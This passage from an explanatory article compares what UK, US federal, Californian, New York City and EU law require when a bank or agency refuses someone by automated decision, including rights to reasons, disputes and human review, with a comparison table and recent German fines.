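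Ana would have much the same rights in Britain as under Article 22. The bank must give her information about the decision, let her make her case, provide human intervention if she asks, and let her contest the result. The reform mainly changes what the bank may do before she objects.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations. This test could be useful in cases like HMRC's suspensions of Child Benefit in 2025, where employees made the decisions but had stopped checking wage records first. Those suspensions came before the new rules, and a court might take a different view of what a meaningful check would have required.

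### Reasons without a review in the United States

American federal law instead gives people who are refused loans a right to the reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough, and the duty applies whether a person or an AI model made the decision.

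Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses an applicant partly because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the applicant disputes something, the agency must investigate at no charge, usually within 30 days, and remove information it can't verify.

Neither Act requires the lender to have a person review the refusal. Once the agency has removed the stranger's bill, Ana can apply again, and the software should give her a better score. For her problem, this may work better than a European review because it corrects the record that every other lender will use. An exception made by a bank employee would change only that one decision.

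The American approach is much weaker when the data are accurate. If Ana's score fell because she missed two payments while she was in hospital, the agency has nothing to correct. She would need a lender to use discretion, and an American lender can refuse to discuss her explanation. In Europe she could at least require the lender to consider it.

Regulations that California's privacy agency completed in 2025 generally require businesses, from January 1, 2027, to let people opt out of automated technology used for significant decisions, including lending. A business can skip the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who has the authority to change the decision. But the state's privacy law largely exempts financial data covered by federal bank privacy law, so Ana probably can't use these rules against her bank.

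### Appeals from decisions by government AI

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers American federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must give the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. They had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the AI, unless they obtained a waiver.

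This is human review, not just access, but "timely" and "where appropriate" leave agencies a lot of freedom. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not cover a simple name match like the one that made Laura lose her benefits, or a calculation like Robodebt's. People in her position can still use the ordinary appeals under benefit laws, whatever kind of software made the mistake.

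### What each law requires of Ana's bank

The table compares a large bank's duties when it has wrongly refused Ana a loan using software alone and she asks for everything she is entitled to.

| Law | Let her reach an employee | Give reasons for the refusal | Have a person review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1609 | Yes, with a good-faith effort | No | No |
| New York City's draft | Yes, or offer an alternative | No | No |
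| EU distance-selling rules | Only to explain a product | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, as part of a review | Yes | Yes |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, as part of a review | Yes | Yes |
| UK rules since 2026 | Yes, as part of a review | Yes | Yes |
| US federal credit laws | No | Yes | No |

Someone in California has the rights in both the first and last rows. She can get written reasons and speak to an employee by phone, but the employee doesn't have to be able to act on those reasons.

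AB 1609 addresses a practical weakness in the laws on human review. A right to human intervention is of little use if Ana can't find out where to send her request, or if the bank's bot doesn't recognise it. She could complain to the data protection authority, but that takes much longer than pressing 0. A better law would combine both approaches by requiring a quick way to reach an employee who can either change the decision or pass it to someone who can. It would also set a deadline for that second person to answer.

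### Enforcement so far

Most of these rules are too new to have produced useful evidence. AB 1609 doesn't apply yet, New York City's rules are still a draft, and the Consumer Credit Directive began to apply about two weeks ago. The British reform and the EU's distance-selling rules began to apply less than a year ago.

Regulators have punished violations of Article 22. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 over an automated refusal of a credit card. The applicant had a good credit score and a regular high income, so he asked why the bank had turned him down, but it gave him only general information about its scoring. The authority objected that he couldn't meaningfully challenge the decision without knowing the reasons for it.

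In 2025, Hamburg's authority announced a larger fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose software had refused credit cards to several customers with good finances. When the customers asked for reasons, this company also failed to explain its decisions adequately.

Both cases were about explanations, so they provide little evidence on whether human review corrects mistakes. A regulator could learn more by having volunteers with a known error in their credit files apply for loans and request a review of each refusal. It could then count how many requests went to a person, how many of those reviewers found the error, and how many had the power to approve the loan. Counting how many refusals banks reverse would not settle the question, because that figure depends on who asks for a review.
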